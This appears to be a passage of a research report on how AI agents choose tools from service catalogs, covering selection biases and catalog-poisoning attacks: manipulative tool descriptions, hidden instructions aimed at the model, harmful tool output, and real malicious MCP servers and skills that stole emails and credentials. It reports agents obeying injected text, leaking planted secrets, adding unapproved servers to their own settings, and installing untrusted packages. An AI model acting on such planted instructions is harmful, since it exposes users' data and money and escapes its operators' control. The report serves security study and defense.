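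In other experiments, agents missed fewer tools. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave agents a keyword search over 511 tools, and the three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the tools in the reference solutions. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tool collections that change over time, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 found 90% of the relevant tools, but only 20% of the tools it retrieved were relevant. Models in that benchmark also struggled to tell current tools from unavailable or overlapping ones, which are numerous in public catalogs.

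A longer list of results doesn't always help. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that language models' accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points when a search returned 100 items instead of 10. The longer list almost always contained something relevant, but it used ten times as many tokens. In the retail tasks, by contrast, models did better with 500 tools than with 50. Extra results probably help when a necessary tool is still missing, and mostly hinder the model once that tool has appeared.

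### Position, labels and wording in a mock store

Small details can decide which service an agent picks from several suitable ones. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels at random. Each of three models made between 3,756 and 3,953 choices among products such as staplers and toothpaste. The researchers gave the agent no preferences and told it to pick something that would suit a typical person.

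Allouah and colleagues then fitted a standard model of consumer choice. It gives each product j a score U_j, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating, number of reviews and general appeal. The probability that the agent chooses product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

The researchers varied the details at random, so the model can separate a label's effect from the quality of the product that has it. The first two rows of this table follow from their estimates for eight identical products, each of which would get 12.5% of the choices if position didn't matter. The other rows start from a product with a 10% chance of being chosen.

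| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share for the best position | 27% | 37% | 20% |
| Share for the worst position | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% chance, after adding an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| 10% chance, after adding a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 10% chance, after raising the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models favored the top row but preferred different columns. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top increased sales about as much as halving its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price increase of only about 17%.

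Position still affected the models' choices when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a ranked list in JSON, the text format in which ARD registries return their results, so the page layout wasn't the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 now favored the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to consider price made them more sensitive to it and reduced the influence of the "Overall Pick" label, but position still had some effect.

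An agent that shops this way would give a registry a lot of influence over sales. Coinbase's catalog, for instance, lists its hand-picked services above the automatic listings. Review counts could also mislead an agent. Doubling a product's reviews offset a price increase of 17% to 37%, and a review in the ERC-8004 registry on Base costs about a quarter of a cent.

Honest rewording of a product's description could also raise its market share. In each test, the researchers had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent without inventing any features, and ran 200 trials before the change and 200 after. Market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

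Newer models made fewer obvious mistakes. When identical products differed only in price, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed a 1% discount more than 63% of the time, while GPT-4.1 missed a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. A product's position still affected the newer models' choices, and an update could change which positions they favored. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row in its preview version and the top row after its official release.

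All of these models are now old, and the experiment left out much of real shopping. The agents spent no real money, saw only eight products at a time and couldn't open a page with more details. Without a stated preference, there was often no single right choice, so a strong position effect didn't necessarily make the user worse off.

### The first offer in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) let agents talk to the sellers before buying. Some agents represented customers who wanted a restaurant meal or a contractor, and others represented the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

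A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers measured the result as

U = V × F − P

V is the value of getting what the customer wanted, and P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, so even a cheap meal is a loss if the customer required live music and the restaurant has none.

When given the three best-matching businesses, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches. Showing agents 100 search results instead of three reduced the total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what the model could do.

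Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Agents also favored the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors.

Taking the first offer makes sense if all the offers are equally good, but the user does worse if a better offer would have arrived a moment later. In a catalog of agents that quote prices, a seller might therefore gain more from a faster server than from a better service. The effect should matter less for ordinary MCP tools, which an agent usually calls one at a time without asking for competing quotes.

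In the market, position in the search results had almost no effect on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, though two of these models had strongly preferred certain positions in the mock store. The difference probably comes from the task. In the store, agents chose directly from a list of eight, while in the market they saw three identical businesses and could contact all of them before paying. Once agents had contacted the businesses, the order of the replies mattered more than the order of the search results.

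### Newer evidence on position and brand

Later studies suggest that position works mainly as a tie-breaker for some models. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expresses each influence on an agent as an equivalent change in price. When headphones cost the same, every model tested almost always chose the first pair. But being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the models that took price into account. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models that largely ignored price.

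The figures of 3.2% and 14% are far below the doubling of price that Allouah and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The mock store's products differed in brand, rating and reviews as well as price, which may have made price less decisive. If position mostly breaks ties, it will matter most in catalogs with many near-identical services, such as the x402 catalog, which has thousands of them.

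*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested how both list position and brand affected the way Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash ranked products in 14,395 trials. Each product had a real or invented brand name, strong, medium or weak specifications, and one of ten list positions. After allowing for the other factors, position explained about 6.5% of the variation in the rankings and brand explained about 1.2%. A real brand helped most when the product was of medium quality. A new service that is only as good as its established rivals may therefore be at a disadvantage, because an agent may recognize only the rivals' names.

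### Choosing without a catalog

An agent that already knows a suitable company might not search for one. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* can call a tool without searching for it if it knows the tool's exact name, because the call loads the tool's definition automatically.

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested which tools Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, picks when the user doesn't name a product. They gave it 2,430 open-ended requests in real software projects, such as adding a database. The study covered 20 categories of tools and three models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers could identify a clear choice in 85.3% of the responses.

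Claude Code's most common choice was to build the feature itself instead of using a vendor's product. Custom code appeared in 12 of the 20 categories. When asked to add feature flags, which let developers turn parts of a program on and off, Claude Code wrote its own system rather than recommending LaunchDarkly, which sells one. In some other categories it had a clear favorite. Amplifying, the research group that published the study, reports that GitHub Actions made up 94% of Claude Code's picks in one category and Stripe 91% in another.

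When an agent builds a feature itself, the user avoids a new account and a monthly bill, so a preference for custom code should reduce unplanned acquisition. But the user may then have to maintain that code, including security-sensitive parts such as a login system. Ong and Vikati counted which option the agent chose and didn't test whether the custom code worked as well as the product it replaced.

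Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) describes a larger study in which Armature, a marketing company, ran Claude Code, Codex and Cursor through 16,893 sessions in 75 software projects. The agents usually picked a vendor without asking the user. According to Enterprise DNA, they chose Stripe in nine out of ten payment tasks and Neon for 66% of databases.

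The database result is some evidence against the idea that agents simply repeat the names they saw most often in training, because Neon's competitor Supabase reportedly has three times as many mentions in training data as Neon. Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, argues that the project's existing software, vendors' efforts and the user's settings also influence the choice. Armature published only 5,292 of its sessions, and as a marketing company it has an interest in showing that agents' choices matter to vendors. Its percentages may also reflect the selected tasks more than coding work in general.

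The company behind an agent can also influence the choice. Amplifying (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's Dots builds apps by default on its own platform, which runs on Cloudflare, instead of choosing separate third-party services. Amplifying also found that Claude and the Chinese models Kimi and GLM made different choices when it asked the same questions in English and Chinese.

Agents in these studies had no service catalog, so the results can't show whether adding one would lead agents to buy more. With a catalog, agents might subscribe to services instead of writing some custom code, or they might just buy from Stripe or Neon more quickly. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same tasks with and without a catalog and counting the accounts, charges and unused services at the end.

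## Experiments with poisoned catalog entries

In the mock store, an honest rewrite of a product's description could make an agent choose it more often. A dishonest publisher can also influence agents by changing descriptions. Catalog poisoning means publishing or altering catalog entries so that agents choose a harmful service or follow hidden instructions. In 2026, several teams measured how well it works, mostly with agents that had already been shown the poisoned entry.

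### Five kinds of poisoning

Suppose an agent needs a service that sends email, and a dishonest publisher wants to take advantage of it. The publisher can interfere at several points:

| Kind | Step it exploits | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Description written to win selection | Selection | The text makes a harmful service look like the best match |
| Hidden instructions | Reading the entry | The description contains orders meant for the model, possibly about other tools |
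| Imitated name | Selection, or a person's approval | The service has the same name as a trusted provider, or nearly the same |
| Change after approval | Later use | An honest entry passes review, and the publisher then replaces it |
| Harmful output | Use | The service returns a message that steers the agent's next actions |

A single attack can combine several of these methods. Hidden instructions and harmful output work because tool descriptions and results enter the same context window as the user's request, and a model can mistake them for commands. Harmful output isn't in the catalog, so checking the entry can't detect it. A publisher can also buy good reviews, in a registry such as ERC-8004, without changing the entry.

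### From a listing to real harm

When an attack requires the agent to use the bad service, three things have to happen. The search must return the entry, the agent must select it, and using it must cause harm. The probability of harm from one search is therefore

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(selected | retrieved) × P(harm | selected)

where the bar means "given that". The following values are assumptions, chosen only to show how the factors combine:

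| Assumed case | Retrieved | Selected once retrieved | Harm once selected | Harm per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry, susceptible model | 5% | 80% | 50% | 2% |
| Public registry, resistant model | 5% | 80% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Bad entry already among the agent's tools, susceptible model | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The first and third cases have the same attack and the same model, but the risk is 20 times higher in the third, where somebody has already given the agent the bad tool. Most published experiments resemble the third case, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often an agent searching a large catalog would be harmed.

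Even if each search had only a 2% chance of a harmful result, an agent that ran ten independent searches would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of at least one. If a registry handled 100,000 searches at that rate, about 2,000 would have harmful results.

Studies of poisoning usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves their aim. That aim may be to get the agent to select the poisoned entry in one study and to steal data in another, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

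### Descriptions that beat honest competitors

Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, studied bad tools that compete with an honest tool for the same job. They used a language model to rewrite the bad tool's description, then gave an agent 10 to 20 tools, including the honest one and its imitator. An attack succeeded when the agent picked the imitator.

The imitator won in 83% of trials on average. Its descriptions also worked on models not used in the rewriting, averaging 82% across four of them, with a high of 92% for GPT-5. The descriptions contained no obvious commands and read like mild advertising.

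Some of this success takes little skill, because an agent has no strong reason to prefer the legitimate tool when two tools have almost the same description. In a simplified version of the test, plain rephrasing without feedback won 40% of the time, so the more careful rewriting roughly doubled the result.

Competition from honest tools gave limited protection. When three honest tools could all do the job, agents chose the single bad one 76% of the time. With one honest tool and three bad ones, they chose a bad one 95% of the time. Bad tools can easily outnumber honest ones in an open catalog, since two publishers already account for about three-quarters of the listings in Coinbase's x402 catalog. Raising the number of candidates from 10 to 20, mostly by adding unrelated tools, lowered the attack's success rate on one benchmark from 89% to 80%.

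The agents had instructions to choose only one tool, so they had little opportunity to compare the candidates' results. An agent that tried both tools might notice a difference, although a careful attacker would make the bad tool also do its advertised job.

Dai and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank sets of six descriptions, one honest and five manipulated, from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The honest descriptions had an average rank of 4.03 and the carefully rewritten ones 4.00, though a study this small could miss a modest difference. Participants were better at spotting two cruder attacks, which used conspicuous tags or direct commands and averaged about 2.6. They could also compare the descriptions side by side, which a user approving a single tool can't do.

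The experiment included no working malicious tools. It measured the second factor in the chain but not the first or third.

### Instructions in tools the agent never calls

An agent reads every tool description in its context window, including those of tools it doesn't use. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an attack that exploits this. The poisoned tool's description leads the agent to misuse a different, legitimate tool, such as one that can write files. The agent never calls the poisoned tool, so a monitor that watches for calls to it detects nothing.

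The tests used 548 cases based on 45 real MCP servers. An attack succeeded when the agent called the legitimate tool that the attacker had chosen. The highest success rate was 84%, for GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 48% for earlier poisoned descriptions written by hand. The lowest was 7%, for the small Qwen3-8B model with its reasoning switched off. Reasoning made the Qwen3 models more vulnerable. Switching it on raised the rate for Qwen3-32B from 29% to 70%, perhaps because a model that thinks through its instructions is also more likely to carry out the false ones.

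All of these models are now old, and the 84% in particular says little about current agents. The more lasting result concerns the chain, because this kind of attack doesn't need the selection step:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(harm | retrieved)

If a search loads five service descriptions into the context window, the model receives text from all five publishers, even if the agent uses only one service.

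### Eighteen models and twelve frameworks

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested more recent models and examined whether an agent's framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, provides any protection. They ran every combination of 18 models, 12 setups (11 frameworks and OpenAI's plain programming interface) and 45 attacks, 9,720 in all.

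Each agent could use a legitimate server with five tools for handling files and web requests. In the test scenario, someone had also installed a malicious server. The agent's folder contained a planted secret, and the user's request was harmless. An attack counted as successful if the agent read a planted file as instructed, or made a call that contained the secret or the attacker's address.

Agents did so in 22.9% of the valid runs. The differences between models were enormous:

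| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

A newer or larger model isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic's newer models resisted the poisoned entries far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than both its predecessor and a much smaller Mistral model. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each company invested in safety training, though their experiment can't establish the cause.

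Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only 10 runs, but in 4 of those it identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

The choice of framework mattered much less. Nine of the 12 setups had success rates between 23% and 26%, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate check of tool descriptions in the code of any framework. The rate was only 4.6% in AG2, because its way of running tools rarely completed the outgoing call. The models still tried to make the call, so this protection could disappear with a different configuration.

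The overall rate measures how often agents obeyed, but theft was rarer. The secret reached the researchers' stand-in for the attacker's server in 255 runs, or 2.8% of valid runs. This figure is a minimum because in about half of the successful attacks, the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call but didn't forward anything.

The low rates for the best models may understate the risk. The attacks came from published research, so some models may have seen similar ones in training, and the attacks weren't adapted to each model. A determined attacker could keep trying new wording on Claude Fable 5 until something worked. On the other hand, the malicious server was already installed in every run, whereas an attack through a catalog would first need the search to select that server.

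### Selection without theft

In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MCP-ITP despite the similar names, measured selection and harm separately. They used 95 everyday tasks and a benchmark with 527 tools to test attacks with four aims: wasting the user's money, stealing a password-like key, changing the agent's settings and making the task fail. The attack used both the bad tool's description and its output.

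They developed the attack against one model, GLM-4.6, and then tried it unchanged on four others. The last column of this table divides successful thefts by calls to the bad tool:

| Model | Called the bad tool in theft trials | Theft succeeded | Theft rate once called |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 95.1% | 65.9% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 81.1% | 35.1% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.6% | 18.9% | 28% |
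| Kimi-K2-0905 | 40.5% | 10.8% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 called the bad tool almost as often as Qwen3-Max but never handed over the key. A study that measured only tool selection would have rated the two about equally vulnerable. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded, so individual results may be wrong, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

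Two of the aims directly concern unplanned resource acquisition. In the waste trials, the bad tool's output led the agent to make repeated calls, and the cost of the task rose to 32 times its normal level on GLM-4.6 and to about 2 to 3.4 times on the other four models. The settings attack was meant to make the agent add a new MCP server to its own configuration, which would give it tools that nobody had approved. This worked in 64% of trials on GLM-4.6 and in none on GPT-5.

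GPT-5's zeros apply to harms that require the agent to take an extra, suspicious step, such as looking for a key and sending it away. A bad service can also do damage through ordinary use. An agent that selects a fake email service will send the user's messages through it, and if the service charges in advance, the user may lose money as soon as the agent selects it. In such cases the third factor could be close to 100% even for a model that refuses every hidden instruction, and Dai and colleagues' selection rates would be nearer to the real risk. None of these experiments gave the agents a wallet or a payment card, so nobody has measured how often a poisoned entry leads to a purchase.

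The A2M agents also received the relevant tools directly instead of searching for them. Li and colleagues therefore left an earlier attack called ToolHijacker out of their comparison, because it targets retrieval from a large library. Attacks on retrieval deserve more study, since a dishonest publisher could tune its text using the ranking reports that *ard-publish* offers. But wording that ranks well in a search may not be what an agent prefers, so an attacker might have to give up some success at one step to gain it at the other.

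### Checking Agent Cards

A2A's Agent Cards create a similar problem, because clients rely on free text that the publisher wrote. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) sorts the possible manipulations into ten kinds. Some push an agent up the ranking or insert instructions for the model reading the card. Others misstate the agent's skills, for example by offering a weather assistant that also makes cryptocurrency transactions. The rest are meant to get past automated checks, for instance by replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets.

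The researchers probed 36.1 million web domains to see what real cards look like and found 310 valid ones. Two people read every card and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis service, and its description contained an instruction for other agents to recommend that service first. The reviewers saw only the text, so a card they judged harmless could still lead to a dishonest agent.

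Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then tested how well nine language models could catch manipulated cards. They took 60 harmless cards and made ten altered versions of each, one for each kind of manipulation. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. The weakest model, Mistral Nemo, caught 34% of the altered cards.

On the full set of real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that people had judged suspicious or malicious, but it also flagged 14 harmless ones (5.0%). The difference in false-alarm rates matters to a registry because most cards are harmless. If a registry held 10,000 cards and 32 were malicious, about the same proportion as in the survey, a checker with these rates would catch about 31 of them. It would also flag about 170 harmless cards at the lower false-alarm rate or 500 at the higher one, and somebody would have to review them all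 or turn honest publishers away.

The experiment measured whether checkers detected the altered cards, not whether the cards would fool a client. The cards also weren't written to evade the checkers, whereas a real attacker's would be. That may partly explain the contrast with the imitating tools of Dai and colleagues, where none of five detectors flagged more than 6.4% of the descriptions. The two studies also used different detectors, and neither team tried GPT-5.5 on the imitating tools' descriptions.

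### What each defense leaves open

Each defense acts on part of the chain:

| Defense | Factor it can lower | Attack it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Signing and publisher verification | Retrieval and selection of impostors | False or manipulative text from a verified publisher |
| Rejecting duplicate tool names | Selection of exact imitations | Names that are similar but not identical |
| Scanning entries | Retrieval, if the registry removes what it flags | Harmful output, and text that looks ordinary |
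| Descriptions written by the catalog's operator | Retrieval and selection | Harmful output from a tool with an accurate description |
| Pinning a reviewed version | All three, for entries that change later | Entries that were already bad when someone reviewed them |
| Asking the user | Selection and harm | Services that look legitimate to the user |
| Limits on where information can flow | Harm | Selection, and harm through the service's normal use |

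**Signing.** A valid signature shows who published an entry and that nobody has altered it since. This should stop a stranger from listing a service under another company's domain, which ARD's optional trust manifests are also meant to prevent. Signing can't stop a company from making false claims about its own service, or an attacker from making them after taking over a legitimate publisher's domain and signing key. The signature may even make the attacker's entry more convincing. None of these studies tested signing against an attack.

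The framework Pydantic AI does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 attacks in which Shaikh and Montaruli had reused a legitimate tool's name. Its overall attack success rate was 16.6%, compared with 23% to 26% for most other setups. The developers seem to have added the rule to avoid confusion rather than attacks, and an attacker could get around it by changing one letter of the name.

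Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in tool descriptions. It stopped 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 legitimate descriptions. Most of those 9 mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as recommending it for a related job. The scanner missed attacks phrased as company policy or written in other languages, and it couldn't detect attacks that arrived in a tool's output. Language models can also judge meaning, but their results vary widely. In the A2M tests, a small model that checked both descriptions and outputs flagged between 5% and 33% of the bad tools, depending on the attack's aim.

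*Cartograph* (Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues, 2026) sits between an agent and its MCP servers and keeps publishers' text out of the ranking. The organization that runs it has its own language model describe every tool, signs the descriptions and searches only those. Publishers therefore can't raise their ranking directly by writing better descriptions.

The system has run with 374 tools on 22 servers. On 49 test requests written by its developers, it ranked the right tool in the top five 82% of the time, compared with 59% for a keyword search. These tests covered search quality and cost but included no attacks, so the system's security benefit is unmeasured. The operator's model may also use the publisher's description as a hint, so a false claim in that description could survive rewording.

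The closest available evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who paraphrased the A2M descriptions before agents saw them. The rate at which agents called the bad tool fell only from 81% to 73% on average, and for GPT-5 it didn't fall at all. But paraphrasing is supposed to keep the meaning. An operator that tested each tool and described what it actually did might do considerably better, though that would take much more work than rewriting the text.

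To detect changes after approval, Shaikh and Montaruli propose pinning each tool, which means storing a fingerprint of its description and schema and comparing it whenever the agent loads the tool again. They didn't test this. It should reliably detect a changed description, but a remote server can change its behavior while the description stays the same. Pinning a downloaded program is stronger because it fixes the code as well. Both kinds of pinning depend on the reviewer having judged the first version correctly.

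It also isn't clear who should do the checking. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations, which didn't accept any of them as vulnerabilities. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the application should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes a framework, said its library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft said it already tells developers in its documentation to treat MCP servers as trusted. That is reasonable when a developer has picked each server by hand, but an agent that finds servers through a public search has no such basis for trust.

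The ranking study suggests that users who are asked for approval can reject crude manipulation if they read the description. They are unlikely to notice a well-written imitation. In the MCP-ITP attack, the approval request would name a legitimate tool, so the user would have to notice that the action itself was wrong. An approval request is more useful when it describes a consequence, such as sending a particular file to an unfamiliar address, than when it gives only a tool's name.

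The largest measured reduction came from a defense that limits information flow instead of trying to identify bad tools. Li and colleagues had the agent's software treat all third-party output as untrusted and local files as confidential, and check each later tool call against those labels. On GLM-4.6, successful thefts fell from 66% to 21% of trials, and successful changes to the agent's settings fell from 64% to 23%. The agent still called the bad tool in more than 80% of those trials. The wasted cost fell from 32 times the normal level to 9 times. They tested this defense on only one model, and it would do little about a fake email service, because the user wants that service to receive the messages.

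## Malicious listings found in public catalogs

In those experiments, researchers wrote the poisoned entries and usually gave them to the agents. Attackers have been publishing their own malicious listings since at least September 2025, and security companies have documented hundreds. Few reports record whether a person or an agent chose the listing, so it is hard to tell how much each case shows about agents that pick services for themselves.

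### An email tool that copied every message

Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, offers an MCP server through GitHub. On September 15, 2025, a developer with no connection to the company uploaded a copy called postmark-mcp to npm, the main download site for JavaScript packages. The copy sent email as described. Two days later, version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that blind-copied every message to the developer's own address.

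Koi, which sells software for detecting changes like this, published its findings on September 25. The harmful version was available for about eight days before the developer deleted the package, after Koi got in touch. The deletion did not remove it from computers that already had it. Postmark said it had never published its own server on npm before the incident, so anyone who looked there for the official tool would have found an imitation.

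Koi guessed that about 300 organizations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, each by a separate organization. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported only 1,643 downloads in total. Koi also said the tool had won developers' trust over 15 good versions, but by The Hacker News's dates, all 15 came out within two days. A public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), supports Koi's central finding that version 1.0.16 sent email data out by blind copy.

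Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* explained that a developer has to install a server like postmark-mcp and give it access to email, so people chose the server and agents only used it. The server stole emails by adding an extra recipient itself, which gave the agents little chance of noticing.

### Fake skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that can read files and run commands on its user's computer. Users extend it with skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts. They get skills from a catalog called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish there.

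Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported at the start of February that 341 were malicious. One campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, accounted for 335 of them. Its skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarizers and misspelled versions of ClawHub's own software. A "Prerequisites" section in their instructions told Windows users to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners couldn't open. It told Mac users to paste a command into a terminal. The command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

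Some of the other six worked as advertised but also attacked the user. Two tools for searching a prediction market contained a command, hidden around line 180 of the code, that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever somebody ran a search.

Few reports give the number of people who installed a particular skill. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* gives 7,743 downloads for a fake ClawHub tool that ClawHub removed on February 3, a day after Snyk found it. The publisher returned the same day with a renamed version, which soon had nearly 100 installs. The 7,743 figure may be far too high, because according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank above legitimate skills.

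OpenClaw agents can evidently install skills themselves, since Koi wrote its report in the voice of one that regularly fetched new skills. But it is unclear from the reports on the campaign whether any victim's agent had picked a malicious skill. The Mac instructions seem to be written for a person, although an agent with terminal access could also follow them.

### What the scanners missed

ClawHub first responded by letting users report skills, according to Secure Blink. It then added automated checks by VirusTotal, which tests files with many antivirus programs, and by a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the catalog from February to May and found five malicious skills that people could still download.

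Two listings were presented as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A third listing, omnicogg, had its malicious command hidden in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, more than many scanners will read. Another security company had exposed omnicogg in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

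The last two skills made money for their publishers without installing malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers. It fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and told the agent to always use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the agent's recommendations at any time by editing the list.

The other, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet to launch a new token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price. Of these cases, it comes closest to a catalog entry that causes unplanned purchases. Unit 42 doesn't say how many agents paid or whether their users understood the scheme. Some users may have wanted to gamble on a new token, though presumably on fairer terms. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

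### Look-alikes on a trending list

The best-documented case from the second half of 2026 occurred on skills.sh, a catalog run by the hosting company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs it day by day. On July 2, somebody copied the open-source AI tool Paperclip into a GitHub account with a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by July 5. They were harmless at first so that they could gain installs and a reputation.

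On July 11, the attacker added a command to a setup document that came with the skills. The main skill files described ordinary tasks and sent the agent to that document only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. The command downloaded a program that searched up to 127 places on the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and similar secrets, then sent what it found to the attacker. The text called the attacker's copy the only supported version and warned agents against the real one.

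Zenity Labs found the skills on August 1 by having an agent run them in an isolated environment. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of the report, but by then they had been harmful for about three weeks. Their install counts totaled more than 1.7 million, but several were near 300,000, which suggests that many installers took the whole set and were counted more than once. One skill also had 2,264 installs on the first day in the record, which is a lot for a copy that was three days old. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were, or whether people or agents chose the skills.

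Other reports from that summer describe similar delays and disguises. Zenity (2026) reported a different skill that was installed more than 250,000 times over several months and reached the top 150 of a popular registry. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server that offered text formatting and summaries. After three tool calls, it began sending the agent instructions to look for passwords and keys. The attackers spread it by proposing changes to public projects on GitHub, so it didn't depend on an agent searching a catalog.

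| Listing | Reported reach | Time available while harmful | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp on npm, September 2025 | 1,643 downloads, all versions | About 8 days | Developers |
| Fake ClawHub tool, February 2026 | 7,743 downloads | Not reported; removed a day after discovery | Not recorded |
| omnicogg on ClawHub, spring 2026 | Not reported | About two months or more | Not recorded |
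| Paperclip look-alikes on skills.sh, July 2026 | More than 1.7 million installs, with repeats | About 3 weeks | Not recorded |
| Skill in a registry's top 150, reported August 2026 | More than 250,000 installs | Several months | Not recorded |

### When agents did the installing

The clearest evidence of agents installing untrusted software comes from a test with harmless packages. Many websites now publish an llms.txt file to help AI agents read the site. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found 8,265 of these files on 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, large companies and technology firms. On 120 sites, the files pointed to software packages or domains that nobody had registered. Some of the names were probably typos or leftovers from abandoned projects.

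The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that would contact them when run. The first response, from a Fortune 500 company, came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that these programs included coding agents such as Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

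An llms.txt file isn't a service catalog, but like an ARD file, it is published on the publisher's own domain for agents to read. The publishers here were honest, and proof of who owned the website would not have caught their mistakes. However, the agents were following directions from a site they were already reading rather than choosing among competing services, and the records don't show whether a person approved the installation.

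Asking people for approval may not help much. Aikido, a security company, traced a package name that a language model had made up and that spread as people and agents copied skills containing it. Aikido found that agents followed the skills' instructions literally, and it expects most people to approve the prompt that appears before the package runs.

### How operators tried to keep bad listings out

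Catalog operators often removed malicious entries within a day of a report. They were much slower to find such entries on their own, so most of the harm probably happened before anyone reported them.

ClawHub now has several scanners, including one from NVIDIA since June, but *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) shows that they often disagree. ClawHub also uses a language model to judge skills on five points. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined the model's verdicts on software engineering skills. Skills did best on how they install themselves, where 68% got a clean verdict. The rest raised a note or a concern, and that is too many for the operator to block them all.

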